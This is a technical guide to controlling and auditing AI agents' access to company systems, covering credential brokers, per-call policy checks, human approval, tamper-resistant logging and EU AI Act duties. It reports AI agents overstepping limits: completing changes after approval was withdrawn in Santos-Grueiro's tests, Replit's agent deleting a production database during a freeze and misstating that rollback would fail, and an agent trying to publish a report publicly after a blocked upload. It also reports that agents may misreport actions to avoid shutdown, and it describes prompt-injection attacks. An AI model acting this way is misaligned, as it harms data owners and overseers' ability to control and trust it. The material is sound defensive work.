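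Those measurements leave out the approval layer, though. Approval by several models or a person could take far longer than the broker does. Strict checks also send some legitimate work back for a second approval. When He and Yu allowed no change in the system's state, the broker rejected 4.2% of requests in their simulated workload. A company can limit delays by reserving this process for dangerous changes. If ordinary access is slow, employees may go back to putting keys in files, and Surapani and colleagues argue that the governed route has to be easier than the ungoverned one.

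Systems that accept only static keys are a harder problem. Datta (2026) explains in *Railway's security incident* that anyone with the connection string for a Prisma Postgres database can read and write all of it, because the password in the string cannot be made read-only or limited to certain tables. Creating a new string doesn't disable the old one. A company can keep the password in a broker and let agents send only approved queries, but the password still gives full access to the database. Replacing it after every task would be safer, provided the company also disables the old one. If several agents were working at once, that could cut off some of them mid-task, so the broker would have to wait until none were using the password or give each agent its own.

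The exposure calculation counted only the agent's credentials, but the broker can reach all 20 resources at any hour. A company that adopts just-in-time access therefore moves much of the standing privilege to the broker rather than eliminating it. If the broker fails, no agent can make changes. He and Yu ran three copies of their broker and kept emergency accounts for people, which agents cannot use.

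At 07:28 on 20 October 2026, an attacker used an unknown flaw to read files on the servers where Railway builds its customers' software, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). The files gave the attacker a credential meant only for completing builds. An internal scheduling system accepted this credential as proof of a trusted client and gave the attacker access to records of other builds, including some of their secrets. After further exploits, the attacker obtained and decrypted stored secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. TechRadar (2026) reported in November that thieves had used customers' stolen keys to run up about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use.

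Railway stored secrets for customers' applications rather than running a broker for agents, but a broker's vault would be just as attractive to attackers. Short-lived credentials would have helped only partly. Railway's engineers received an alert six and a half hours after the break-in and replaced the build credential three and a half hours later. A 15-minute credential would have expired long before then, but an attacker who could still read the server's files might have collected the next one. Checking what the credential was for would have helped more, because the scheduling system would then have refused it. A company can likewise run separate brokers for, say, billing and payroll, with no credential that works at both.

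## Checking each action and asking for human approval

A credential determines which systems an agent can reach for the next few minutes, but not whether a particular call makes sense when the agent makes it. Suppose that at 02:21 the billing agent has found the fault and holds a valid credential to restart the report service once. A payment run has just started and is sending its results to that service, so a restart now could lose some of them. The credential still allows the restart, so to prevent it the company has to check the call as well.

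### Deciding and enforcing

The policy decision point, which the credential broker consults before issuing access, can also decide whether to allow individual tool calls. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision. For agents, this is usually a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that receives every tool call and forwards only the permitted ones. This division lets the security team change a rule in one place instead of in every tool.

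Suppose the company has this rule: an agent may restart the report service if both the agent and its user have that permission, the task is a repair of the billing report, and no payment run is active. When the agent calls its restart tool at 02:21, the gateway holds the call and sends the decision point this request:

```
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "engineer-417" },
  "action": { "name": "restart" },
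  "resource": { "type": "service", "id": "report-service" },
  "context": {
    "agent": "agent-billing-repair",
    "task": "billing-report-repair",
    "time": "2026-12-07T02:21:00Z",
    "payment_run_active": true
  }
}
```

The decision point returns:

```
{
  "decision": false,
  "context": { "reason": "payment run in progress" }
}
```

The gateway passes the refusal and the reason to the agent, which tries again at 02:26, after the payment run has finished. Only the time and "payment_run_active", which is now false, have changed. The decision is now true, so the gateway forwards the call. The agent uses the same credential both times.

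The gateway reads the names of the user and the agent from the signed token and gets the status of the payment run from the payment system. If it relied on the agent for that status, an attacker who controlled the agent could evade the rule by supplying a false one. The gateway cannot check calls that bypass it, as a call with a stray token would have done at PocketOS, so the billing server should accept restarts only from the gateway.

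### What AuthZEN standardises

The two messages follow *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, eds., 2026), a standard from the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN working group that became final in January 2026. Each request must include a subject, an action and a resource, and may include a context. The answer is true or false, with optional further information. Because the format is standard, a company can buy a gateway from one supplier and a decision point from another. A gateway can also send several requests in one message and have the decision point stop at the first refusal. The gateway could then check both the database query and the restart before the repair begins.

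Gazitt and colleagues let suppliers choose the policy language and how the decision point works. They also don't define what "payment_run_active" or any other context field means, so the people who set up the gateway and the decision point still have to agree on these meanings among themselves.

A true-or-false answer can't express "ask a person first". The decision point can return false and add a hint, for example that the user should log in again with a stronger method, but the standard doesn't specify the hint's format. One of the drafts that the OpenID Foundation approved in June is meant to fill this gap.

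Agents' tool calls often arrive in the Model Context Protocol's format and have to be translated for the decision point. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) proposes a standard translation, called COAZ, that includes the call's parameters. In a sample from the OpenID Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the subject comes from the user's token, the action from the tool's name and the resource from the customer number in the call. Without a shared translation, developers have to write their own for each tool, and a mistake could lead the decision point to check permissions for the wrong customer.

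### Reusing an old "allow"

Checking every call adds a little delay, so developers may be tempted to store an "allow" decision and reuse it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation whose agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker later compromises the component. Because the agent relies on stored decisions, the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions that should require a check on every request. The attacker then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

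A fresh check would have prevented this only if the policy tested something that separates a legitimate call from the attacker's, such as whether the account belongs to the customer who opened the ticket. A company can reasonably reuse a check's result for a minute while an agent reads a harmless table, but it should check again before the agent changes anything.

### Checking again as the change takes effect

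Even a fresh answer can go out of date before the agent uses it. The decision point allowed the restart at 02:26, but another payment run could start a second later, while the call is on its way to the billing server. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service making a change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step as the change. The service makes the change only if it finds an approval for which all of these are true:

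- the person or system that gave the approval has not withdrawn it;
- the facts behind it still hold;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
- it covers this exact operation, target and content; and
- the part of the workflow making the request may still proceed.

Before allowing an action, a service must confirm that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but later withdraws the approval. A service that checked separately for an approval still in force and an approval of version 8 would find both, even though the only approval still in force is for version 7.

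In Santos-Grueiro's design, a program called CommitGate collects signed evidence and picks an approval that passes, and the service checks again as it writes the change. If a separate system holds the approvals, that system issues a single-use reservation for the change. Withdrawing the approval while the reservation is valid may not stop the change, so the reservation should expire quickly. A database can combine the check and the change in one transaction. A restart is harder to protect, because the billing server would have to block new payment runs until the restart finished.

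Santos-Grueiro also tested what agents do without this protection. Each agent had to make a change on a local service and was instructed to proceed only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice of the change, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's filters refused some of its requests.

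| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The agents look more careless in the first column than they were, since their ordinary tools could have revealed only 14 of the 36 changes. Still, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went ahead in nine of those 14 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in eight. Sending a notice takes little effort and worked very well with the stronger models, but the notice has to arrive in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the agent had sent the change along with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

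The protected service refused every unauthorised change, but this was guaranteed because the test judged changes by the same rule the service enforced. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed bugs and tried to publish the results to production after losing approval. All 12 runs without an approval check published to production, while none of the 12 runs with the check did. In 11 of the 12 checked runs, the agent instead published to a staging environment, which it had separate approval to use and which its instructions named as the fallback.

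CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Refusals of legitimate work may be a bigger drawback than the delay. When 16 requests to change the same record arrived together, only one succeeded, because that change made the other 15 approvals out of date. The check covers only the facts that someone put in the policy, so if the policy left out payment runs, the billing server would restart the service in the middle of one.

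### Tracking where information came from

Some attacks combine calls that are harmless individually, such as reading a customer's note and then sending an email. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system built to catch such sequences. It uses mandatory access control, which applies central rules to every program that no program can change for itself.

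SEAgent keeps a graph of the current task, with a point for each user, agent, tool call and database and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trusted. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against a set of rules. The matching rule determines whether SEAgent allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

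One rule denies any path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. If the company labels its tool for reading customers' notes as external and unfiltered, and the restart tool as moderately sensitive, the agent can restart the report service after reading only "report_runs", but not after reading the notes.

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data for simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. They measured useful work on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where correctness is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the expected ones:

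| Tools needed for the task | Correctness, unprotected | Correctness, SEAgent | Legitimate tasks SEAgent flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70.33% | 74.73% | 0% |
| Two | 79.27% | 71.34% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 5.13% |

The differences go both ways, so some of them are probably noise. In a test with SEAgent's memory component for multi-round conversations switched on, average correctness was 68.29%, against 72.97% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call this difference modest, but on tasks with two tools correctness fell from 74.39% to 50%. SEAgent did well in a separate test with teams of agents, but that test ran without labels or enforced rules, so it couldn't measure how much the rules reduce performance.

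The protection also depends on accurate labels. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose labels and people correct them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a model that labelled tools from their descriptions without human help. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action in turn, labelling errors let through 14% of the tools that the bans should have stopped. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a missing or wrong label can remove its protection without warning.

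### The Replit deletion

Ji and colleagues assume that an agent exceeds its task only when hostile input misleads it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit exceeded its task with no attacker involved. Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to production systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

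The freeze was evidently only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had access to delete production data. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies the security guidance in an agent's instruction files, so later text in the model's input can override it. The company could enforce a freeze by setting the decision point to refuse every change to production until the freeze ends, or by giving the agent a read-only account.

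Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separation is probably the most valuable, because it works whatever the model does. Newer models follow written rules much more reliably. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models went ahead after a notice in only one of 95 runs, but even that is too often for an action like deleting a database.

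### Choosing which actions need a person

Lemkin's agent also had instructions not to proceed without human approval. Like the freeze, such an instruction is a control only if the gateway holds the call until someone approves or rejects it.

Someone has to choose which calls to hold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the system first applies rules that block dangerous actions, then rules that approve low-risk ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. If the billing agent's owner later gave it more tools, the result might be:

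| Action | Can the company undo it? | Damage if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "report_runs" | Nothing to undo | Very low | Allow |
| Restart the report service outside a payment run | Mostly | Low | Allow |
| Correct a malformed billing record | Yes, with a saved copy | A customer may pay the wrong amount | Ask a person |
| Delete a billing table | Only from a backup | Very high | Refuse |

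Blocking an agent from deleting tables, rather than sending each request for approval, saves the approver from having to spot a deletion among many routine requests. An administrator who needs to delete a table can still do so through the PAM system.

### What the approver sees and what then runs

For the billing record, the approver needs to see the customer, the old and new values, who requested the repair, and what the agent read before proposing the correction. Many prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends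 that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action.

A refusal may not stop an agent that can reach the same result another way, a problem raised in the same study. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A refusal should therefore cover the effect as well as the command. If the approver rejects the new billing amount, the gateway should also block the agent from entering it through a different tool.

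Once someone approves an action, the system has to run that action and nothing else. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all for flaws that have since been fixed, in which three agent products failed to do this. In 12, the product ran something that the approval had never covered, such as a command with arguments that the approval prompt had hidden. In the other five, the product still treated an approval as valid after a relevant change. In one case, it ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so the collection is poor evidence of how common the flaw is in other products.

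It can also happen by accident. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit, sent two changes to the same ticket in one message, and the approver accepted both. The first change produced a new version of the ticket, so the approval for the second no longer matched. With all five models, LangChain still applied the second change.

To prevent this, the system can tie each approval to one exact change, as He and Yu's certificates do, and to the version of the record that the approver saw. If the action runs a script, the approval has to cover the script's contents as well as its name.

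### The approval load

Suppose 5% of the company's 240,000 daily tool calls need approval and each approval takes one minute. Reviewing those 12,000 calls would take 200 hours a day, or 25 full-time reviewers making 480 decisions each. If only 0.1% of calls need approval, reviewers would make 240 decisions a day, which would take four hours and average one request for every 33 tasks.

Hiring 25 people might not improve safety much. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which frequent requests train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. It compares this to attacks that flood a person with login notifications until the person approves one. Approvals given this way also undermine accountability, because the log records approval by a person who never really considered the action.

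The largest measurement of human approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of this coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts. To see whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

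An automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Adding the human refusals would have stopped only six more commands than the 937 it blocked. Anthropic sells this reviewer, and the testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own systems, so the gap between the reviewer and humans may be smaller in practice. Because the reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, it is a useful addition to fixed rules but a poor replacement for them. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, which is sound advice only if they review them much more carefully than the testers did.

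*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a slower change, over months, among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the period, so a general loosening of standards is a less likely explanation. But the agents may have started writing better code, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

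Fewer approval prompts don't guarantee that people will read each one more carefully. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They then saw only 10.9 prompts on average, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that reached them. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they had left most decisions for later. The study was small and no real money or data was at stake, but it gives a company reason to test its approval system before relying on it.

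People could approve a plan instead of each step, an approach NIST mentions as "flight plans". Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely or have more opinions about them. For the billing repair, the engineer could approve one plan to read "report_runs" and restart the report service once. The gateway would then have to refuse any action outside that plan, or the approval would be only another written instruction to the agent.

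With the rate at 0.1%, six people could each make 40 of the 240 daily decisions. The company could test whether they are paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake request that they should refuse, much as Anthropic did.

### Permitted actions taken for the wrong reason

Suppose the billing agent misreads an error code and restarts the report service when the real fault is a malformed record. The user and the agent both have permission, the task is a repair of the billing report, and no payment run is active. Every field matches the request that the decision point correctly allowed at 02:26, so no permission rule can allow one and deny the other. Adding a field for the agent's reason would help little, because the same model that made the mistake would fill it in.

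An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message, and the agent gave the attacker access. It made exactly the calls the homeowner had asked for. A rule against using messages to open doors would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked the homeowner's request.

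A human approver could have caught the false ID by comparing it with the daughter's real one. To catch the mistaken restart, the engineer would have had to look up the error code and diagnose the fault herself, which was most of the work she had given the agent.

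## Recording what agents do and on whose behalf

The morning after the repair, an investigator may want to know why the billing agent restarted the report service and who asked it to. She has to rely on what the company's systems recorded during the night, because the agent may take different steps if she runs the task again.

### The record of one tool call

At 02:17, before the restart, the agent queried the billing database to find the fault. With invented values, a complete record of that query might look like this in the SIEM:

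```
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T02:17:04Z",
  "user": "engineer-417",
  "agent": "agent-billing-repair",
  "instance": "run-2",
  "task_id": "task-5093",
  "call_id": "task-5093-call-4",
  "tool": "database-query",
  "arguments": {
    "table": "report_runs",
    "columns": ["run_id", "status", "error_code"],
    "run_date": "2026-12-07",
    "max_rows": 500
  },
  "policy_decision": { "result": "allow", "rule": "billing-read-v3" },
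  "credential_id": "cred-6620",
  "approval": "not required",
  "result": { "status": "success", "rows": 1 }
}
```

The gateway can write this record by combining the names in the signed token with the decision from the policy decision point and the credential's reference number from the broker. The "instance" field holds the run number of one copy of the agent. The task needs its own number because one copy may crash and another may finish the task.

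Without the arguments, "database-query" could mean one row or the whole customer table. The rule's version matters because someone may have changed the rule since. An investigator also learns more from "not required" under "approval" than from a blank, which could mean that the approval went missing.

Before forwarding a call, the gateway should log everything except the result, then add the result in a second entry with the same call number. If the gateway crashes between the two entries, investigators can still see that the call may have gone out.

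### Joining the entries

Other systems record parts of the same event:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:16:58 | Agent platform | task-5093: run 2 requests a database query for engineer-417 |
| 02:17:01 | PAM system | task-5093: issues cred-6620 as the database account "tmp-6620" |
| 02:17:04 | Billing database | "tmp-6620" reads one row of "report_runs" |
| 02:27:10 | PAM system | task-5093: deletes "tmp-6620" |

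The task number is a correlation identifier, a value that several systems copy into their entries about the same piece of work. The database never receives the task number, but the PAM system's entry links "tmp-6620" to the task, and the agent platform's entry links the task to the engineer. Some databases also let a program label its connection, and the broker could put the task number in that label. If the agent's software attaches the label, a compromised agent could use another task's number, so the account name is better evidence.

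Matching entries by time alone works badly at this scale. The company's 200 agents together make about 8.3 calls a second. If two systems' clocks can differ by up to two seconds in either direction, about 33 calls fall within the four-second window around any database entry.

Many developers already use a suitable identifier. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how software runs, groups the steps of one request, called "spans", into a "trace" with a shared number. A transaction token can carry a similar number. Either number links the steps only if each program passes it on, so a single old application that doesn't can split the record in two.

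### Where attribution is lost

| How the agent acts | What the other system records | Where to find the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Through a shared service account | "billing-service" read a table | The credential broker or the gateway |
| In the engineer's browser session | The engineer changed a ticket | The agent platform, or security software on her laptop |
| Through a sub-agent | The main agent, or an unfamiliar one, read a table | The agent platform's record of the handover |

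If the broker lends a service account to one task at a time, the checkout times show which task was using it. If five tasks share the account at once, the investigator has to compare the database's queries with the arguments in the gateway's records. She may be unable to tell which agent sent a query if two agents sent identical ones. Giving each task its own temporary account avoids this problem.

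An agent that controls the engineer's browser is harder to trace. It clicks in a session where she has already logged in, so the ticket service receives its requests from her account, her browser and her network address. The agent's software can record which clicks it made. If those records are missing, security software on the laptop may show that the agent was running, but not whether the agent or the engineer made a particular click. The company can keep their actions distinct by giving the agent a separate browser session with its own login.

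A sub-agent that uses a billing agent's credential appears in a database's log as the billing agent. If it has its own credential, the log contains its name but may not show who created it or for whom. The actor field in a delegated token can carry that chain of delegation. Otherwise, the agent platform has to record the parent task, the sub-agent's identifier and the instructions it received.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment error that arises in a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent has a narrow job and its own part of the log, so investigators struggle to determine which one caused the error. The agencies recommend a unified audit log for all exchanges between agents. They also warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring, in which case the agent platform's log shows that the agent called a tool but not everything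 the tool did.

### Adapting session recordings

PAM products often record an administrator's session as a video of the screen or a list of typed commands. An agent that calls tools through an API has no screen to record, so the equivalent is the sequence of requests and responses at the gateway, which investigators can search by table name or task number. For an agent that uses a command line, the PAM system can record each command and its output. Video is still useful for an agent that operates a browser, because click coordinates mean little without a picture of the page.

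A recording of a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script did, so the company also needs the script's contents or the server's log of file changes.

The agents run 8,000 tasks a day at 12 minutes each, which produces 1,600 hours of session recordings. That is too much for people to watch in full, since it would take 200 reviewers eight hours each. The company can keep the recordings for investigations and use the action records to choose which ones people should examine.

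### Actions, prompts and stated reasoning

Records of the agent's actions alone would show that it read "report_runs" and then restarted the report service, and whether it had permission. They would not show whether it misread an error code or followed an instruction in a customer's note.

If the record also includes the engineer's prompt and the text the agent retrieved, an investigator can see what the engineer asked for and what the agent had in front of it when it chose the restart. If error code 71 means "malformed record" and the agent restarted the service anyway, the investigator has good evidence of a mistake. If a note in the retrieved text contained instructions for the agent, prompt injection is likely, and the investigator can search for the same note in other tasks.

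Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. A line such as "code 71 means the service has stopped responding" could point directly to the error. But like the PocketOS agent's explanation, the reasoning may leave out what influenced the choice, so it is only a lead to check. Retrieved text is stronger evidence because the agent's software can copy it directly from the tool's response without relying on the model's description, though it still doesn't prove which sentence influenced the model.

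The company could reasonably record every action the billing agent takes, and keep the prompt and retrieved text only for tasks that change something. It won't know in advance which tasks those are, so it has to hold the text until each task ends and then decide whether to keep it. If a hijacked agent steals data without changing anything, however, the company will have discarded the text from that task.

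### Checking the agent's report against other logs

At 02:21 the gateway refused the agent's request to restart the report service during a payment run. If the agent had then told the engineer that the restart had succeeded, the agent platform would have recorded the request and the agent's message. But the gateway's log would show the refusal, and the billing server's log would show no restart until 02:26.

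Agents make errors, as Replit's agent did when it wrongly ruled out a rollback. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may also misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. They recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

The logs have to come from independent sources. A summary written by the agent is still a single source, even if the company copies it into three databases. The billing server's entry is better evidence because the server records the restart when it happens, regardless of what the agent reports.

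Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes a newer proposal, an open standard for hardware-attested evidence about agents as they run. Hardware attestation generally uses a key inside a chip to sign a statement about the software on a machine. This can make a forged record easier to detect, but a model's explanation may still be false even when the record of it is genuine.

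### Privacy and secrets

Prompts and retrieved text can contain information the security team has no reason to read. An employee may mention an illness while asking an agent to rearrange her meetings, and the billing agent may retrieve a customer's complaint about debt collectors. Copying this text into the SIEM makes it available to more people and may preserve it after the company has deleted the original.

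OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* make recording prompts, model outputs and system instructions opt-in. They warn that prompts and outputs are likely to contain sensitive information, including personal data, and allow software to filter or shorten them.

The company can send action records to the SIEM and put the text in a separate encrypted store with a shorter retention period. Each action record would contain a reference to the text and its cryptographic fingerprint, so an investigator can later check whether anyone has altered the text. Analysts would request access to the text through the PAM system, which would record who read it and why.

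Arguments need the same care, because they can carry personal data even when the company has switched off prompt recording. A search for a customer by name puts that name in the action record.

Secrets in logs are a more urgent problem. If PocketOS's agent platform had logged the contents of every file the agent read, the log would have contained the token that could delete the production database, and anyone with access to the log could have used that token. Software can remove text that looks like a key before the record leaves the machine, though it may miss a password with no recognisable format. A broker that never gives the agent the password also helps. If a secret reaches the logs, the company should replace it as well as delete the entry, because backups and exports may contain copies.

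### How much data this produces

The company's agents make 240,000 tool calls a day. The amount of text it keeps for each call determines the size of the logs:

| What the company keeps | Per call | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action record | 2 KB | 480 MB | 88 GB |
| Action record and new text | 5 KB | 1.2 GB | 220 GB |
| Action record and the model's full input | 50 KB | 12 GB | 2.2 TB |

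Much of the difference between the last two rows is repeated text, because the agent's software typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each call adds 3 KB of text, the input grows from 3 KB to 90 KB over a 30-call task and averages 46.5 KB. Storing only the new text preserves nearly the same information, provided the software also records when it shortens the conversation to make room.

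Even 2.2 TB is not much for a large company to store, but many SIEM suppliers charge by volume, and long logs are hard to search. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured, which makes it harder to extract meaningful information. The storage totals leave out the entries that the PAM system, the database and the other services write about the same calls.

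Developers who use traces to study performance often keep only a sample. If the company kept one trace in ten, it would lose about 90% of its restart records. It can sample harmless reads, but it should keep every record of a privileged change, a refusal or an approval.

### Protecting logs from the agents they describe

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake or an attack. The billing agent therefore needs an account with no permission to write to log storage. The gateway and the other systems send their log entries to a separate machine through accounts the agent cannot use. They should send each entry immediately, especially from a laptop, where an agent running under the engineer's account may be able to delete local files.

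The log store should be append-only, accepting new entries but blocking changes and deletions until the retention period ends. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly save the latest one outside the store.

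An attacker may try to prevent a log entry from being written instead of deleting it later. If the gateway numbers the calls within each task, a jump from call 6 to call 8 shows that one is missing. If the agent bypasses the gateway, its call leaves no gap in the numbering and may appear only in the destination's own log.

Companies sometimes have to delete logs, for example when a retention period ends or a record contains someone's medical details. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. Under this rule, the insider's request to delete the firewall logs in their patching scenario would have waited for review. The reviewer should come from outside the team that owns the agent, since that team may have reasons to want a record deleted.

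### Common log formats

A SIEM can search for one user across several agent products only if the products use the same field names or the SIEM translates them. Two shared vocabularies are developing. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) covers security events, such as logins and file changes. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI mainly help developers follow and debug their software.

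OCSF version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI operations, according to AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support*. They cover the model, the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and the role of each message. In lmodel's rendering of the schema, these fields can appear in events about API calls, databases and running processes. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, shows how to record an agent's tool call as an OCSF API event. Its example puts the agent in the field for the acting user, so a company that copies it has to record the engineer somewhere else.

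OpenTelemetry's agent conventions have fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation, but no dedicated fields for human approvals, policy decisions or the user whose authority the agent is using. Microsoft's agent-event schema for its SIEM, Sentinel, has an optional field for the acting user, as well as fields for the source and target agents, the tool, the session and the model's "thought process". At version 0.1.0, the schema has no dedicated fields for approvals, policy decisions or credentials. A company that wants the full billing record has to add those fields itself.

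The OpenTelemetry conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new names for existing fields. The project moved them to a separate repository in June, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports no official release there as of 21 August. In October, *OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described them as unstable and warned that a dashboard relying on an old field name can miss data without producing an error. A search for the billing agent's calls could miss records in the same way. Fngi suggests translating names into a fixed set when exporting the data and regularly checking that the expected records arrive.

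Even so, more products are adopting the format. Anthropic began exporting OpenTelemetry traces from its Claude Platform as a public beta in October, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). For other products, someone has to write the code that produces the records. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which agents do much of that work and engineers review it. OCSF's and OpenTelemetry's maintainers have also begun collaborating to bring security and operational records together.

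### When the EU AI Act requires logs

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. For most high-risk systems, the Act does not specify individual log fields.

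Nannini, Smith and colleagues explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the Act has no legal category for agents, so the duties depend on what an agent does and whom it affects. They classify an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but find nothing that would make ordinary coding and IT operations agents high-risk. The logging duty probably doesn't apply to the billing agent, but it would if the agent were used to judge customers' creditworthiness.

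These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade association, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the recruitment agent, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028.

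The technical standards for logging were still drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, and the European standards bodies aimed to finish them in the last quarter of that year. Data protection law already applies to personal data in the logs, whatever the agent's risk category, so the six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't justify keeping every prompt indefinitely.

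## Detecting misuse and error from the logs

Nobody can read 240,000 tool calls a day, so the SIEM has to pick out the few that need review. It can check each entry against a fixed rule, match entries from different systems, or measure how far an agent departs from its usual behaviour.

### Fixed rules

The PAM system issued cred-6620 for the billing agent's task-5093 and deleted the account behind it at 02:27. A fixed rule can raise an alert if that credential appears with another task number, on another machine or after the account is deleted. Suppose the agent wrote the password into a file, and someone tried it from a laptop at 02:24. That one log entry would trigger the alert, and an analyst would see at once that the credential had been used on the wrong machine.

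*AI Agents Are Exceeding Permissions at Scale* (Kale, 2026) describes a check that works with long-lived keys. The security team lists the keys stored on each server that runs an agent tool, then searches the cloud provider's logs for uses of those keys from any other address.

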